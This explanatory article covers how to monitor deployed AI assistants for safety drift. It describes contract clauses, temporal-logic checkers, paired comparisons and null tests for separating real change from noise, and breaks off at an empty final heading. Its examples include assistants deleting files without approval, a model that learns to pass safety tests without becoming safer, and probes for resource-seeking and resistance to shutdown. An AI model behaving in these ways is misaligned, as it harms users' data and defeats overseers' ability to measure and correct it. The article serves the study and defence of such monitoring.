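# Monitoring the safety of AI assistants in sustained use: per-commit and per-round checks compared with one-shot benchmarks

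## What a one-shot benchmark assumes, and how sustained use breaks the assumption

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, a system that learns from text and produces text in reply. Some assistants, such as coding assistants, can also read files, run commands and edit projects. Developers and outside evaluators usually check an assistant's safety with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. They run the benchmark before release and publish a score. People then use the assistant for months, while its makers rewrite its instructions, the company hosting the underlying model may alter that model, and single conversations or projects grow very long. Monitoring in sustained use means testing the assistant repeatedly during this period against a fixed written list of required behaviours.

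Monitoring AI systems after release is a young practice. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected practitioners' views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) through three workshops and a review of 87 papers. They report that practitioners agree such monitoring is necessary but have very few settled methods for doing it. Practitioners said they lacked ways to set a performance baseline and to decide how large a deviation should trigger action. The paper also lists how often to monitor as an open question.

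### What the score estimates

In a one-shot benchmark, an evaluator runs a fixed set of tasks once on one configuration of a system and reports the result as a score. For a safety test, a natural score is the breach rate, the share of responses that break a stated rule. Let *b* be 1 when a response breaks the rule and 0 when it does not. With tasks *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, configuration *c* and time *t*, the score is

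$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b(x_i;\, c,\, t)$$

So the score is an average over chosen tasks, for one configuration, at one time.

The choice of tasks already limits the conclusions an average score can support. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the questions in the set are only a sample, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. For safety, generalized accuracy is nearly always the one that matters, because users care whether an assistant will delete files in their own situation rather than in forty scripted ones.

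A configuration also includes more than the model's name. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider serving it, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates, the inference settings (such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing words) and whether safeguards were on. Two providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. The guidance mostly concerns tests of what a model can do and excludes tests of how it tends to behave, but the same details apply to both.

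In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much a score can change when only the configuration differs. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant on 401 multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, BBQ (social bias) and SafetyBench (general safety). They used both the ChatGPT website and the API, the interface that programmers and most benchmarks use, with web search on and off, and asked each question three times in each condition. On SafetyBench with search off, the API answered 88.5% correctly and the website 85.9%. With search on, the website scored higher, at 84.4% to the API's 80.6%. On BBQ, the gaps between website and API were not statistically significant, though with search off the gap was about as large as on SafetyBench.

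All 4,812 responses were collected within one week, so the passage of time explains little of the variation. A benchmark run through the API without search would have tested a different system from the one website visitors use. Even with everything held constant, answers changed between runs, and in the worst condition 21% of questions got inconsistent answers over the three runs. Multiple-choice accuracy is quite different from a coding assistant's conduct, so the sizes of these effects should not be assumed to apply to coding assistants.

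People who rely on a published score assume that the system in use now is the same one that was tested, with the same breach rate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains why this assumption has been workable for models. A developer trains a model, freezes its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and gives it to evaluators to test. The developer then releases the same model, so the evaluators' findings stay valid until the next version, when they test again.

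### Three ways behaviour moves

That account concerns the model, but an assistant also includes instructions, tools, settings, safeguards and the text it has processed so far. Its behaviour can therefore change even when the model's weights don't.

Some changes to an assistant leave a record. A team may edit the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any user's message), add a tool, change a setting or switch to a newer model. If the team keeps these things under version control, each edit is recorded as a commit. In a per-commit check, every commit triggers a run of the probe set, a fixed collection of test inputs, or probes, each written to show whether the assistant keeps a particular rule. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends this arrangement for business systems, with any change to code, model version or prompt starting an evaluation that the new version must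 pass. Software engineers have long tested ordinary code this way.

For coding assistants, "commit" has two easily confused meanings. A commit may change the assistant itself, as when its makers edit its prompt, or it may change the code the assistant is writing for a user. Both can trigger a check, but the first kind of check examines a new version of the assistant, while the second examines the latest work of a version that may not have changed.

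Other changes leave no record that the team can see. Most assistants call a model hosted by another company, which can alter the model without changing its name. *AI Assurance* warns that a system which passes today may fail tomorrow because the provider quietly updated the model. Bugs in the serving software, misconfigured templates and quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory and computing time) can also cause changes, according to the International Network, which notes that the effects can be hard to see in aggregate results. Because a silent change produces no commit, it doesn't trigger a per-commit check. The team therefore needs a scheduled check that runs the same probes every day or every week, whether or not anyone knows of a change.

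The third source is use itself. A language model responds to its context, which is everything it can read at that moment, including the instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the output of its tools. At the start of a session, the instruction to ask before deleting files may be a large part of that context. Eighty requests later, it may be one line among many thousands. Some assistants also save notes between sessions, and in a coding project the assistant later reads its own earlier work. The input is then no longer like the input in the test, even though nobody has edited the assistant and the provider has changed nothing. To find a decline of this kind, a tester needs a per-round check, which measures the assistant at successive rounds of the same session or project. A round is one cycle of request, work and result.

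The three checks do not fully substitute for one another. A per-commit or scheduled check normally starts each probe in a fresh session, so it can pass every time even when the assistant fails in long sessions. A per-commit check can also lead a team to blame its latest commit for an unannounced change elsewhere. Suppose the provider alters the model on Tuesday and the team edits the prompt on Thursday. Thursday's check fails because of the new model, but the team reverts its harmless edit and the fault remains. A scheduled check on Wednesday would have revealed the fault before the edit.

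*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for continuing evaluation, also addresses how long an evaluation's conclusion holds. It divides the work into calendar-based review, continuous monitoring, scheduled challenge and reassessment after a triggering event, and does not require every test to run all the time. These activities correspond roughly to the three checks. Reassessment after an event covers known commits, and the calendar-based activities cover unannounced changes. *R-BED* presents the benefit of this division as a hypothesis, so it supports the reasoning for matching checks to sources of change more than any claim that doing so works in practice.

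### Systems that learn while people use them

The assumption would fail more radically if a model's weights changed during use, as they do in continual learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Evaluators test CodeBot and find that it refuses to write malware and writes secure code by default. Normally, its weights would then stay frozen until the developer trained a second version. Under continual learning, they change each time users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, users have a model that no evaluator has tested, and no release marks when the old report stopped applying.

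A model that keeps learning from its users can become less safe even if none of them is attacking it. Suppose a user objects to a refusal by explaining that he is a security professional, which is often true. A model that learns from user satisfaction picks up the pattern that objections usually come from legitimate users, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less. Safety training isn't stored separately in the weights, so later learning can overwrite it. Constant testing doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may also learn from the tests and get better at passing them without getting safer.

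The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sharply distinguishes learning that changes a model's weights from memory and document retrieval, which leave the weights alone. The distinction matters for repair, because an operator can delete a bad document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad lesson from a model's weights. It matters less for testing, because an assistant that has saved six months of notes about a user may also behave differently from the one evaluators tested, even with identical weights. A benchmark run with an empty memory would miss the difference.

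The argument is based on an invented product and includes no measurements. As of January 2026, it also described continual learning at scale as still to come for frontier models. The ordinary sources of change are enough to justify repeated testing today. Continual learning would make silent change constant instead of occasional, and no stable version would remain as a reference unless the developer kept a frozen copy. As one response, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a deployed model may move from its tested state and automatically re-evaluating it if it passes that limit. This requires a way to measure how far the model has moved, which assistants with frozen weights need just as much.

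### A coding assistant that must ask before deleting files

Take a coding assistant with this rule: before deleting any file, it must ask the user and wait for a yes. The rule is one clause in the assistant's contract, a written and versioned list of things that the assistant must or must not do. The contract stays fixed while the assistant changes, so that a different result means different behaviour and not a different standard. (*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) uses "evaluation contract" for something else, a statement of which claim a measurement supports and under what conditions.)

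Without a fixed standard, two testers can disagree about whether the same system failed. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positive rates and found bias against Black defendants. The developer answered that the tool met a different definition of fairness, based on calibration across groups. More data would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides had never agreed on which definition to apply.

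Suppose that a named reference version of the assistant breaks the deletion rule in 2% of the situations where it applies. This measured rate is the baseline. A later change, perhaps an edited prompt or an altered model, raises the true rate to 6%. With these invented figures, the assistant would make about 60 unapproved deletions in 1,000 such situations, instead of 20.

A rise of this kind is drift, a change from the baseline that is larger than measurement noise explains. It may come overnight or creep in over weeks. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, uses a simpler measure between consecutive versions *t* and *t*+1:

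$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\,[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

Here *g* gives the type of outcome for request *x*, such as answering, declining or authorising an action, and *D* is the share of requests whose outcome type differs. For the deletion rule, the two types would be "asked first" and "did not ask", and a rise from 2% to 6% implies a *D* of at least 4%. *D* counts improvements as well as failures, so *RADE* treats a nonzero value as a reason to inspect requests, not as a failure in itself.

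Benchmark answers also vary by chance. When Encarnación and colleagues compared repeated API runs with search off, pairs of answers to the same question disagreed 4.3% of the time on SafetyBench and 8.9% on BBQ, even though the version had not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged system to show how much apparent drift is noise.

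A team that monitors the deletion rule may raise a false alarm, deciding that behaviour has changed when it has not, and spend a day looking for a fault that does not exist. It may also notice a real change late. The detection delay is the time, or the number of probes, between the change and the alarm. If the team tests only on Mondays and the rate jumps on a Tuesday, the delay is at least six days, and longer if Monday's test looks normal.

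The test result may well look normal even after the breach rate rises from 2% to 6%. Suppose the team runs 100 probes, each a small project with a request that makes deletion tempting, such as tidying a cluttered folder, and every probe has the same independent chance of a breach. The expected number of breaches is 2 before the change and 6 after it, but a single test can differ considerably from these averages. At the 2% rate, about 98% of tests would produce between 0 and 5 breaches. At the 6% rate, about 97% would produce between 2 and 11. Any count from 2 to 5 falls inside both ranges. Four breaches would occur in about 9% of tests before the change and 13% after it, so a team that counted four would have almost no idea which version of the assistant it had tested.

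## The fixed contract: turning required behaviour into repeatable tests

Even a small change to the contract can invalidate a comparison over time. If someone decides between the March and April tests that overwriting a file counts as deleting it, the breach count may rise even though the assistant behaves as before. Running more probes would reduce random variation, but it would not correct for the changed definition.

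The pressure to change a contract tends to come from whoever is trying to pass it. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, describes a method for building business assistants around written contracts. Under this method, an optimizer, which is a program that rewrites prompts to raise a test score, may not alter the acceptance criteria that determine its own score. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) raises a related objection to systems that automatically loosen their thresholds after a violation, since an attacker could provoke violations until the limits were useless. In its design, a failed contract stops the assistant and alerts a person. Even without an attacker, loosening the limits automatically would make a time series misleading, because the assistant could get steadily worse while appearing to comply.

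The team also needs a separate result for each clause. Song describes a release that raises overall accuracy from 86% to 91% while adding a 4% regression on a compliance rule, such as one against leaking personal data. A team that checked only a single combined score would approve that release.

### From a sentence to a clause

"Ask before deleting" is too loose to test, though it works as an instruction to a colleague. The team first has to decide whether the rule covers temporary files the assistant made itself, and whether "tidy this folder" already counts as permission. Writing these decisions down before the first test matters more than which way the team decides.

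Song asks for test conditions in four categories: ordinary cases, borderline cases, failures of something the assistant depends on, and hostile inputs. For the deletion rule, a borderline case might be a request to "get rid of the old stuff". In a failure case, the question to the user might time out. Song insists that missing evidence is different from a verified negative, and by the same reasoning the assistant should not treat the lack of an answer as approval. A hostile case could be a text file in the project containing a claim that the user has approved all deletions in advance.

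The tester should also record whether the assistant was given the rule. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an audit of test environments for tool-using assistants, separates clauses the assistant could see from those found only in maintainers' comments and those the auditors supplied themselves. Only the visible clauses can count towards its headline results. Breaking the deletion rule is a failure to follow an instruction if the rule is in the system prompt, but otherwise it only shows what the assistant does by default.

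A person or program then has to judge each run. Song allows three verdicts: pass, fail and indeterminate, which means the judge could not reach a conclusion. For quality rules, indeterminate verdicts are left out of the calculation and reported separately. For safety rules, they count as failures. Otherwise, the assistant would look safer if the judge began to reach a conclusion less often.

The last part is the tolerated breach rate. Song's template requires the assistant to pass all *k* repeated runs of every test case for safety rules. An assistant that breaks the deletion rule 2% of the time would pass five runs of one probe about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), but it would pass five runs of each of 20 probes, or 100 runs, only about 13% of the time. The reference version of the assistant, with its 2% baseline, would usually fail before anything had changed. A team could treat this failure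 as correct and fix the assistant, or set a tolerance above zero.

When the contract tolerates some breaches, a lower tolerance takes more test runs to verify. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for regression-testing assistants, passes an assistant only when the lower end of a confidence interval for its pass rate reaches the threshold. By that standard, 100 runs without a breach would support a tolerance of 3% at 95% confidence, but a tolerance of 1% would need about 300.

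The finished clause might look like this, with invented entries:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | R01, contract version 1.0 |
| Scope | Every file in the user's project, except files the assistant created in the same session |
| Test condition | 100 small projects, each with a request that makes deletion tempting |
| Breach | The assistant deletes a file before the user has said yes to a question naming that file |
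| Judge | A program that reads the order of questions, answers and deletions in the log |
| Tolerated breach rate | 3% of runs |

The tolerance limits how often an assistant may breach the contract, and the baseline is the starting point for measuring how much that rate has changed. An assistant whose breach rate rises from 0.5% to 2.5% is still within the limit, though it has drifted a long way from its baseline.

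A contract must also limit excessive caution, because an assistant that asked permission before every action would never break R01 but would be impractical to use. Song therefore counts avoidable abstentions and sets a limit on them. These are cases in which the assistant refused or passed the decision to a person although it had the evidence and authority to act.

### Single actions, sequences and meaning

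The simplest clauses concern one output or one tool call, such as "Never delete anything outside the project folder." A short program can check the path in each deletion command using very little computation, and it always gives the same verdict on the same log. But it finds only what its author thought to look for. A program that searches for the usual delete command will miss a script that the assistant writes and runs to delete files.

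R01 cannot work this way, because an identical deletion command is a breach before the user's yes and perfectly acceptable after it. The judge needs the whole sequence. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, built a system called ContrAgent for such rules. It uses linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Let *d* be true at any step where the assistant deletes a file, and *y* at any step where it asks and receives a yes. Adapting one of their rules, about refunds that need a prior policy check, gives

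$$(\neg d \;\,\mathsf{U}\;\, y)\;\lor\;\mathsf{G}\,\neg d$$

where U means "until" and G means "always". Either no deletion happens until the user approves, or no deletion happens at all.

ContrAgent turns the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which is a short list of states with a rule for moving between them. This one has three states: waiting, where it starts, approved and failed. An approval moves it from waiting to approved, and a deletion while it is waiting moves it to failed, where it stays. To judge a run, the program goes through the log one step at a time and looks up the next state.

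Now take a log with three steps. The assistant asks about *a.txt* and gets a yes, deletes *a.txt*, and then deletes *b.txt*. The log passes, because the first yes moved the automaton to approved and it stayed there. The formula says "no deletion before the first approval", which is weaker than the rule the team had in mind. The repair is to make each deletion use up its approval:

| Current state | After an approval | After a deletion |
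|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Failed |
| Approved | Approved | Waiting |
| Failed | Failed | Failed |

The same log now fails at its third step. The English sentence had the same gap, but it was much easier to overlook there. A full version of the contract would also compare the file named in the question with the file deleted, and ContrAgent has a test for matching such values.

ContrAgent can use a language model to draft formulas from written policies, and translates each one back into ordinary language for a person to review. The checking itself uses no language model. The same checker can block actions as they happen or check recorded logs afterwards. Each contract also has a separate assumption about the environment, such as that a policy service supplies valid information, so that a failure of the service doesn't count as misconduct by the assistant.

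Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded customer-service runs from 23 models. The false-alarm rate stayed below 1% for 19 of them. The contracts caught between 54.7% and 100% of unsafe runs, although the two 100% results are based on only 14 and 3 unsafe runs. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where Xiao and Liu work, so an independent replication would be useful.

A second test shows why results should be reported separately for each clause. Claude 3.7, an older model, reached the right outcome in four out of four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. When Xiao and colleagues also required zero rule violations, the figure fell to 0% in all three domains. One rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, caused nearly all of the drop. With that rule excluded, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%. A team that saw only the combined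 score might have concluded that the model was broadly ignoring its policies.

Some requirements, such as "The question must make clear what the user will lose", depend on meaning and can't be checked by matching a pattern in the log. A person or another model has to read the question and decide. Song has at least two experts label a sample independently, and treats persistent disagreement as a likely sign that the rule itself is ambiguous. Human and model judges both make mistakes, and a hosted model can also change without notice, which changes the standard being applied. It therefore makes sense to split a requirement and have a program check as much of it as possible. Code can check whether the assistant asked before deleting, so the judge only has to assess the wording of the question.

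### Tolerated rates and limits on drift

The most developed definitions of an acceptable breach come from Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*. Bhardwaj divides requirements into hard ones, where a single violation breaks the contract, and soft ones, which the assistant may break briefly if it recovers. The full contract is

$$C = (P,\; I_{\text{hard}},\; I_{\text{soft}},\; G_{\text{hard}},\; G_{\text{soft}},\; R)$$

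*P* holds the conditions that must be true at the start. The *I* terms are conditions on the state of the session, the *G* terms are limits on actions, and *R* lists corrective steps for soft violations. Let *C*ₕₐᵣ𝒹(*t*) and *C*ₛₒ𝒻ₜ(*t*) be the shares of hard and soft requirements that the assistant meets at step *t*. Over a session of *T* steps whose starting conditions hold, the assistant (*p*, *δ*, *k*)-satisfies the contract if

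$$\Pr\,[\,C_{\text{hard}}(t)=1 \text{ for all } t \le T\,] \ge p$$

$$\Pr\,[\,\text{whenever } C_{\text{soft}}(t)<1-\delta,\; C_{\text{soft}}(t')\ge 1-\delta \text{ for some } t' \in [t,\, \min(t+k,\,T)]\,] \ge p$$

With ten soft requirements, *p* = 0.95, *δ* = 0.1 and *k* = 3, the assistant may break one soft requirement at any time. If it breaks two, it must be back to one or none within three steps. At least 95% of sessions must meet this condition, and at least 95% must contain no hard violation.

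The chance of at least one violation grows with session length. In Bhardwaj's example, an assistant complies at 99% of steps, each independent of the others, yet only about 37% of its 100-step sessions are free of violations. A tolerated violation rate of 1% is therefore meaningful only if the contract specifies whether it applies to steps or sessions.

The triple of *p*, *δ* and *k* can also be read in different ways unless the contract defines it. Two papers that cite Bhardwaj's framework describe these terms in ways that don't match his definition. *AgentAssay* describes *k* as a number of consecutive observations over which the pass rate must exceed *p* and drift must stay below *δ*. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes *δ* as a statistical confidence term.

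Bhardwaj also defines a drift score for each step:

$$D(t) = w_c\,\bigl(1 - C(t)\bigr) + w_d\,\mathrm{JSD}\bigl(P_{\text{observed}}(t)\,\|\,P_{\text{reference}}\bigr)$$

Here *C*(*t*) is the weighted share of requirements met, and the two weights *w* add up to 1. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the assistant's recent mix of actions with the mix in a compliant reference session. It is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no actions in common. The second term is meant as an early warning, since an assistant that starts asking fewer questions changes its mix of actions, and this may happen before it deletes anything without permission. The mix also shifts when the user wants a different kind of work, so the term is easier to interpret on a fixed set of probes than in live sessions.

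To set a limit on drift, Bhardwaj assumes that it grows at a natural rate *α* and that corrections reduce it at a rate of *γ* times its current size, with some random noise. Drift then settles around an average of *α*/*γ*. With *α* = 0.02 and *γ* = 0.2, the average would be 0.1. The mathematics is standard, but the result depends on *α* staying constant. If a provider replaces the model, *α* may change, and the old limit would then no longer apply.

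The experiments are less convincing than the definitions. Across 1,980 sessions and seven models, Bhardwaj reports that assistants under contract detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that assistants without one missed. But only the assistants under contract received the rules in their prompt, and they also had a monitor that could request a second attempt, so the comparison can't separate the effect of enforcing a contract from that of telling the assistant what it contains. GPT-4o-mini was both the main judge and one of the models tested. Bhardwaj has also withheld implementation details because of a pending patent, which makes the results hard to check.

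When an assistant broke a soft requirement, the system asked it to try again and scored the corrected answer. This is a fair way to measure what users receive, but it can hide a decline in the assistant's own behaviour, because an assistant that needs correcting twice as often as last month may end up with the same score. A team that wants to track that behaviour should count breaches before any correction.

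### Contracts compared with contract-free monitoring

The clearest comparison of monitoring with and without contracts concerns changes in an assistant's surroundings. Many assistants use skills, which are saved written procedures for jobs such as deploying a web service. A skill can stop working when a web address moves or a software package changes. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, a tool for finding such skills. It uses a language model to identify the details a skill depends on, then checks only those. For example, it checks a version number in an installation command but ignores the same number in a comment.

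The contract-free alternative checked every address, version and setting it could find. It had a false positive rate of 40% and found 30% of the real problems. SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, including 250 where a value had changed harmlessly. With all five language models that Fan and colleagues tried, every alarm it raised identified a real problem (100% precision). Its recall, the share of real problems found, ranged from 24% with the weakest model to 76% with the best.

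These figures come from a test in which SkillGuard received a list of known changes and had to match them to skills. Fan and colleagues also ran it on 49 real skills without such a list. It flagged 14, of which 12 were on the list of outdated skills fixed in advance, and missed 10 others. Precision was 86% and recall 55%. (The two apparent false alarms later turned out to be genuine.)

SkillGuard monitors the environment a skill relies on, not the assistant's dispositions. If the assistant stopped asking before it deleted files, SkillGuard would raise no alarm as long as every address and package still worked. The result applies to behavioural contracts only by analogy: deciding what matters before measuring can remove a great many false alarms, but anything the contract leaves out goes unnoticed.

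### When the contract goes out of date

That omission is the main objection to fixing a contract. Bensalem and colleagues argue that nobody can list every possible failure of an AI agent at design time, and they describe maintaining contracts as conditions change as an open problem. ContrAgent's misses support their argument. Its contracts caught 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe recorded runs, and correcting the most influential fact that the checker read from the logs raised this only to 75.4%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining quarter to gaps in what the contracts cover.

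Contracts also become outdated. R01 protects only files, so if the assistant later gains access to a database, it could delete every customer record without breaking the rule.

Song proposes comparing real use with the contract and sorting the failures by cause. If the contract and the probes both cover the situation, the assistant needs fixing. If a clause applies but no probe tested it, the team adds one. The contract needs to change only when no clause fits or the clause is ambiguous. Song presents no controlled experiment for this procedure, but the sorting is useful because it stops teams from rewriting the contract whenever a result is awkward.

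The contract's version number should go up only when the required behaviour changes. Under Song's rules, a clause keeps its identifier even after it is retired, and its replacement gets a new one. Adding probes creates a new version of the probe set, and the team reruns the old and new assistants on it. The records have to show which standard applied. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose storing each set of behavioural rules as a signed document that nobody can alter, and attaching its version number and a digital fingerprint of its text to every decision. They designed this for approving live actions, but it would work equally well for test results.

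Before switching, the team should apply the old and new contracts to the same assistant. Suppose version 2.0 replaces clause R01 with R02, which also covers overwriting. The team judges 200 recorded runs of the current assistant against both clauses and finds that four (2%) break R01 and ten (5%) break R02. Because the runs are the same, the extra three percentage points come entirely from the new definition, and the team can read the six additional runs to see whether they are what it meant to catch. If a new version of the assistant breaks R02 in 12 of 200 runs a month later, the team should compare that with the ten earlier R02 failures. Comparing it with the four R01 failures would wrongly suggest that failures had tripled.

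The team can judge old recordings again only if those recordings contain the behaviour in question. A new clause about databases needs new probes, which the team has to run on both the reference version of the assistant and the current one. If the provider has already withdrawn the reference model, the new clause starts a new series, though the unchanged clauses can keep their old baselines.

Side-by-side runs cannot reveal a harm that neither version mentions. Keeping complete logs, not just scores, at least lets the team check earlier runs for a harm discovered later. If someone notices in June that the assistant has been overwriting configuration files, the team can write a clause about it, apply it to the recordings from March, April and May, and find when the overwriting began.

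## Telling a real change from noise

The breach count can rise by chance even under a fixed contract. Before a team can attribute a rise to drift, it needs to know how much the count tends to differ between two runs of an unchanged assistant.

### Why an unchanged assistant gives different results

Much of the variation arises because a language model's words are chosen partly at random. At each step, the model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the software picks one in line with those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often it picks an unlikely one. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance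 and full compliance. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and requests about self-harm were the most stable. A clause about a borderline matter will therefore probably need more probes than one about something plainly harmful.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent GPT-4o mini identical prompts at temperature 0 and got about 0.24 distinct answers per run, equivalent to about seven different texts in 30 runs. Nicholson compared only the wording, so many of those texts may have meant the same thing.

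Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order of addition. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can decide which one the software picks, which affects the rest of the answer. An answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that regression suites, the repeated tests developers use to catch faults after a change, rely on the false assumption that temperature 0 prevents this.

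Different hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that accuracy at temperature 0 varied across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports variation of up to 9% across 12 such configurations on a set of competition mathematics problems. Those problems need long chains of reasoning, in which an early difference can grow, so a one-line refusal probably varies less.

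Testing at temperature 0 makes results vary less, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose that one probe leads the assistant to delete a file without asking 30% of the time, and that the outcome depends on a single choice between two tokens. At temperature 0 the software would nearly always pick the more probable token, so the measured breach rate would be about 0%, and it would stay there even if the true rate rose to 45%.

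The judge also adds variation. Larsen had two language models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 responses. Llama labeled 5.6% of them as full compliance, and Claude labeled 8.3%. A team that switched judges between two tests could mistake that gap for drift, as could a team that replaced a human rater with a stricter one. A single judge can also be inconsistent. For 154 prompts, one of the tested models gave exactly the same response five times, and for nine of those prompts the Claude judge did not give all five copies the same label.

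The choice of probes matters too, since they are only a sample of the situations users meet. Following Miller, the variance of a measured breach rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of independent probes, *p*ᵢ is the assistant's true breach rate on probe *i*, *σ*ᵢ² is the variance of its results across repeats of that probe, and *K* is the number of repeats. More repeats shrink only the second term, while more probes shrink both. In one of Miller's examples, the rates on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

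### Comparing probe by probe

A team that compares two versions of an assistant can remove some of this noise at no cost by giving both versions the same probes and subtracting the results probe by probe. In this paired comparison, the variance of the difference between versions *A* and *B* is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_A - \hat p_B) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat p_A) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat p_B) - \frac{2}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(p_{A,i},\, p_{B,i})$$

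The last term is the gain from running both versions on the same probes. If both tend to fail on the same ones, their results vary together from probe to probe, and subtracting one from the other cancels that shared variation.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points to be significantly different in an unpaired test. Either pairing or averaging many answers to each problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. The combination works better because pairing mostly removes the variation between problems, and averaging then removes the randomness in the answers, which Wang found was usually most of the remaining noise.

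Pairing helps most when some probes are reliably harder than others, and it helps less for safety clauses with very low breach rates. If every probe has the same 2% chance of a breach, there is no variation between probes to cancel, and the covariance is zero.

### Kaplan's instrument

Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* combines these methods to measure drift. One set of questions tests self-interest by checking whether a model declines chances to gain resources, access or autonomy that its task does not require. Another tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Both sets have 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, which makes 180 probes per set. A third set has 35 plainly harmful requests and no paraphrases. Every version of a model answers every probe twice, and a separate language model classifies each answer as aligned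 or not. Drift is the difference in the share of aligned answers between two versions.

A model that handles one paraphrase of a question badly will probably handle the others badly too, so six paraphrases don't provide six independent pieces of evidence. Kaplan therefore treats each question, with all its paraphrases, as one unit. To calculate a confidence interval, a program draws 30 questions at random from the 30, allowing repeats, and recomputes the drift. It does this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results gives the interval. In the worst case, the similarity between paraphrases tripled the variance, so 360 answers carried only as much information as 120 independent ones. Treating those answers as independent would have made the interval much too narrow.

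For the null test, Kaplan compared the two samples from each of 40 versions. The true difference is zero even if the classifier is badly biased, because the bias affects both samples equally. The self-interest scores of the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a 3-point fall between two single runs is no reason to suspect drift. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which is the number of false alarms expected by chance.

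A null test can also catch faults in the testing software. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) first developed the method to measure whether techniques for running a model more efficiently make its answers worse. It included a technique that in theory leaves the distribution of answers unchanged, so any measured difference pointed to a mistake in the code. This check found two such mistakes.

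A null test covers only the noise present when the team takes the two samples. If both samples come from the same server on the same afternoon, the comparison leaves out differences between servers. Kaplan found that readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points from one server instance to another. A team that compares March with April should take its null samples on different days, or run the old and new versions side by side.

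Kaplan then divided the noise by source. When the classifier scored the same 600 answers a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them. Its inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison, while the models' randomness accounted for 73% to 96%. Adding questions would therefore improve precision much more than using a better classifier. Kaplan reached the same conclusion in an earlier study with a different judge, whose inconsistency contributed 8% to 12%.

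That conclusion concerns inconsistency, but a judge can also be consistently wrong. When the same judge scores both versions, a constant offset cancels, as Kaplan argues, but the error from missing a fixed share of breaches does not. In a side test on medical advice, his classifier recognised 77% of the answers known to be harmful and wrongly flagged none of the correct ones. With such a judge, a true rise of 10 points in harmful answers would appear as 7.7 points, so the team would see the right direction but underestimate the increase.

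### The smallest change a test can find

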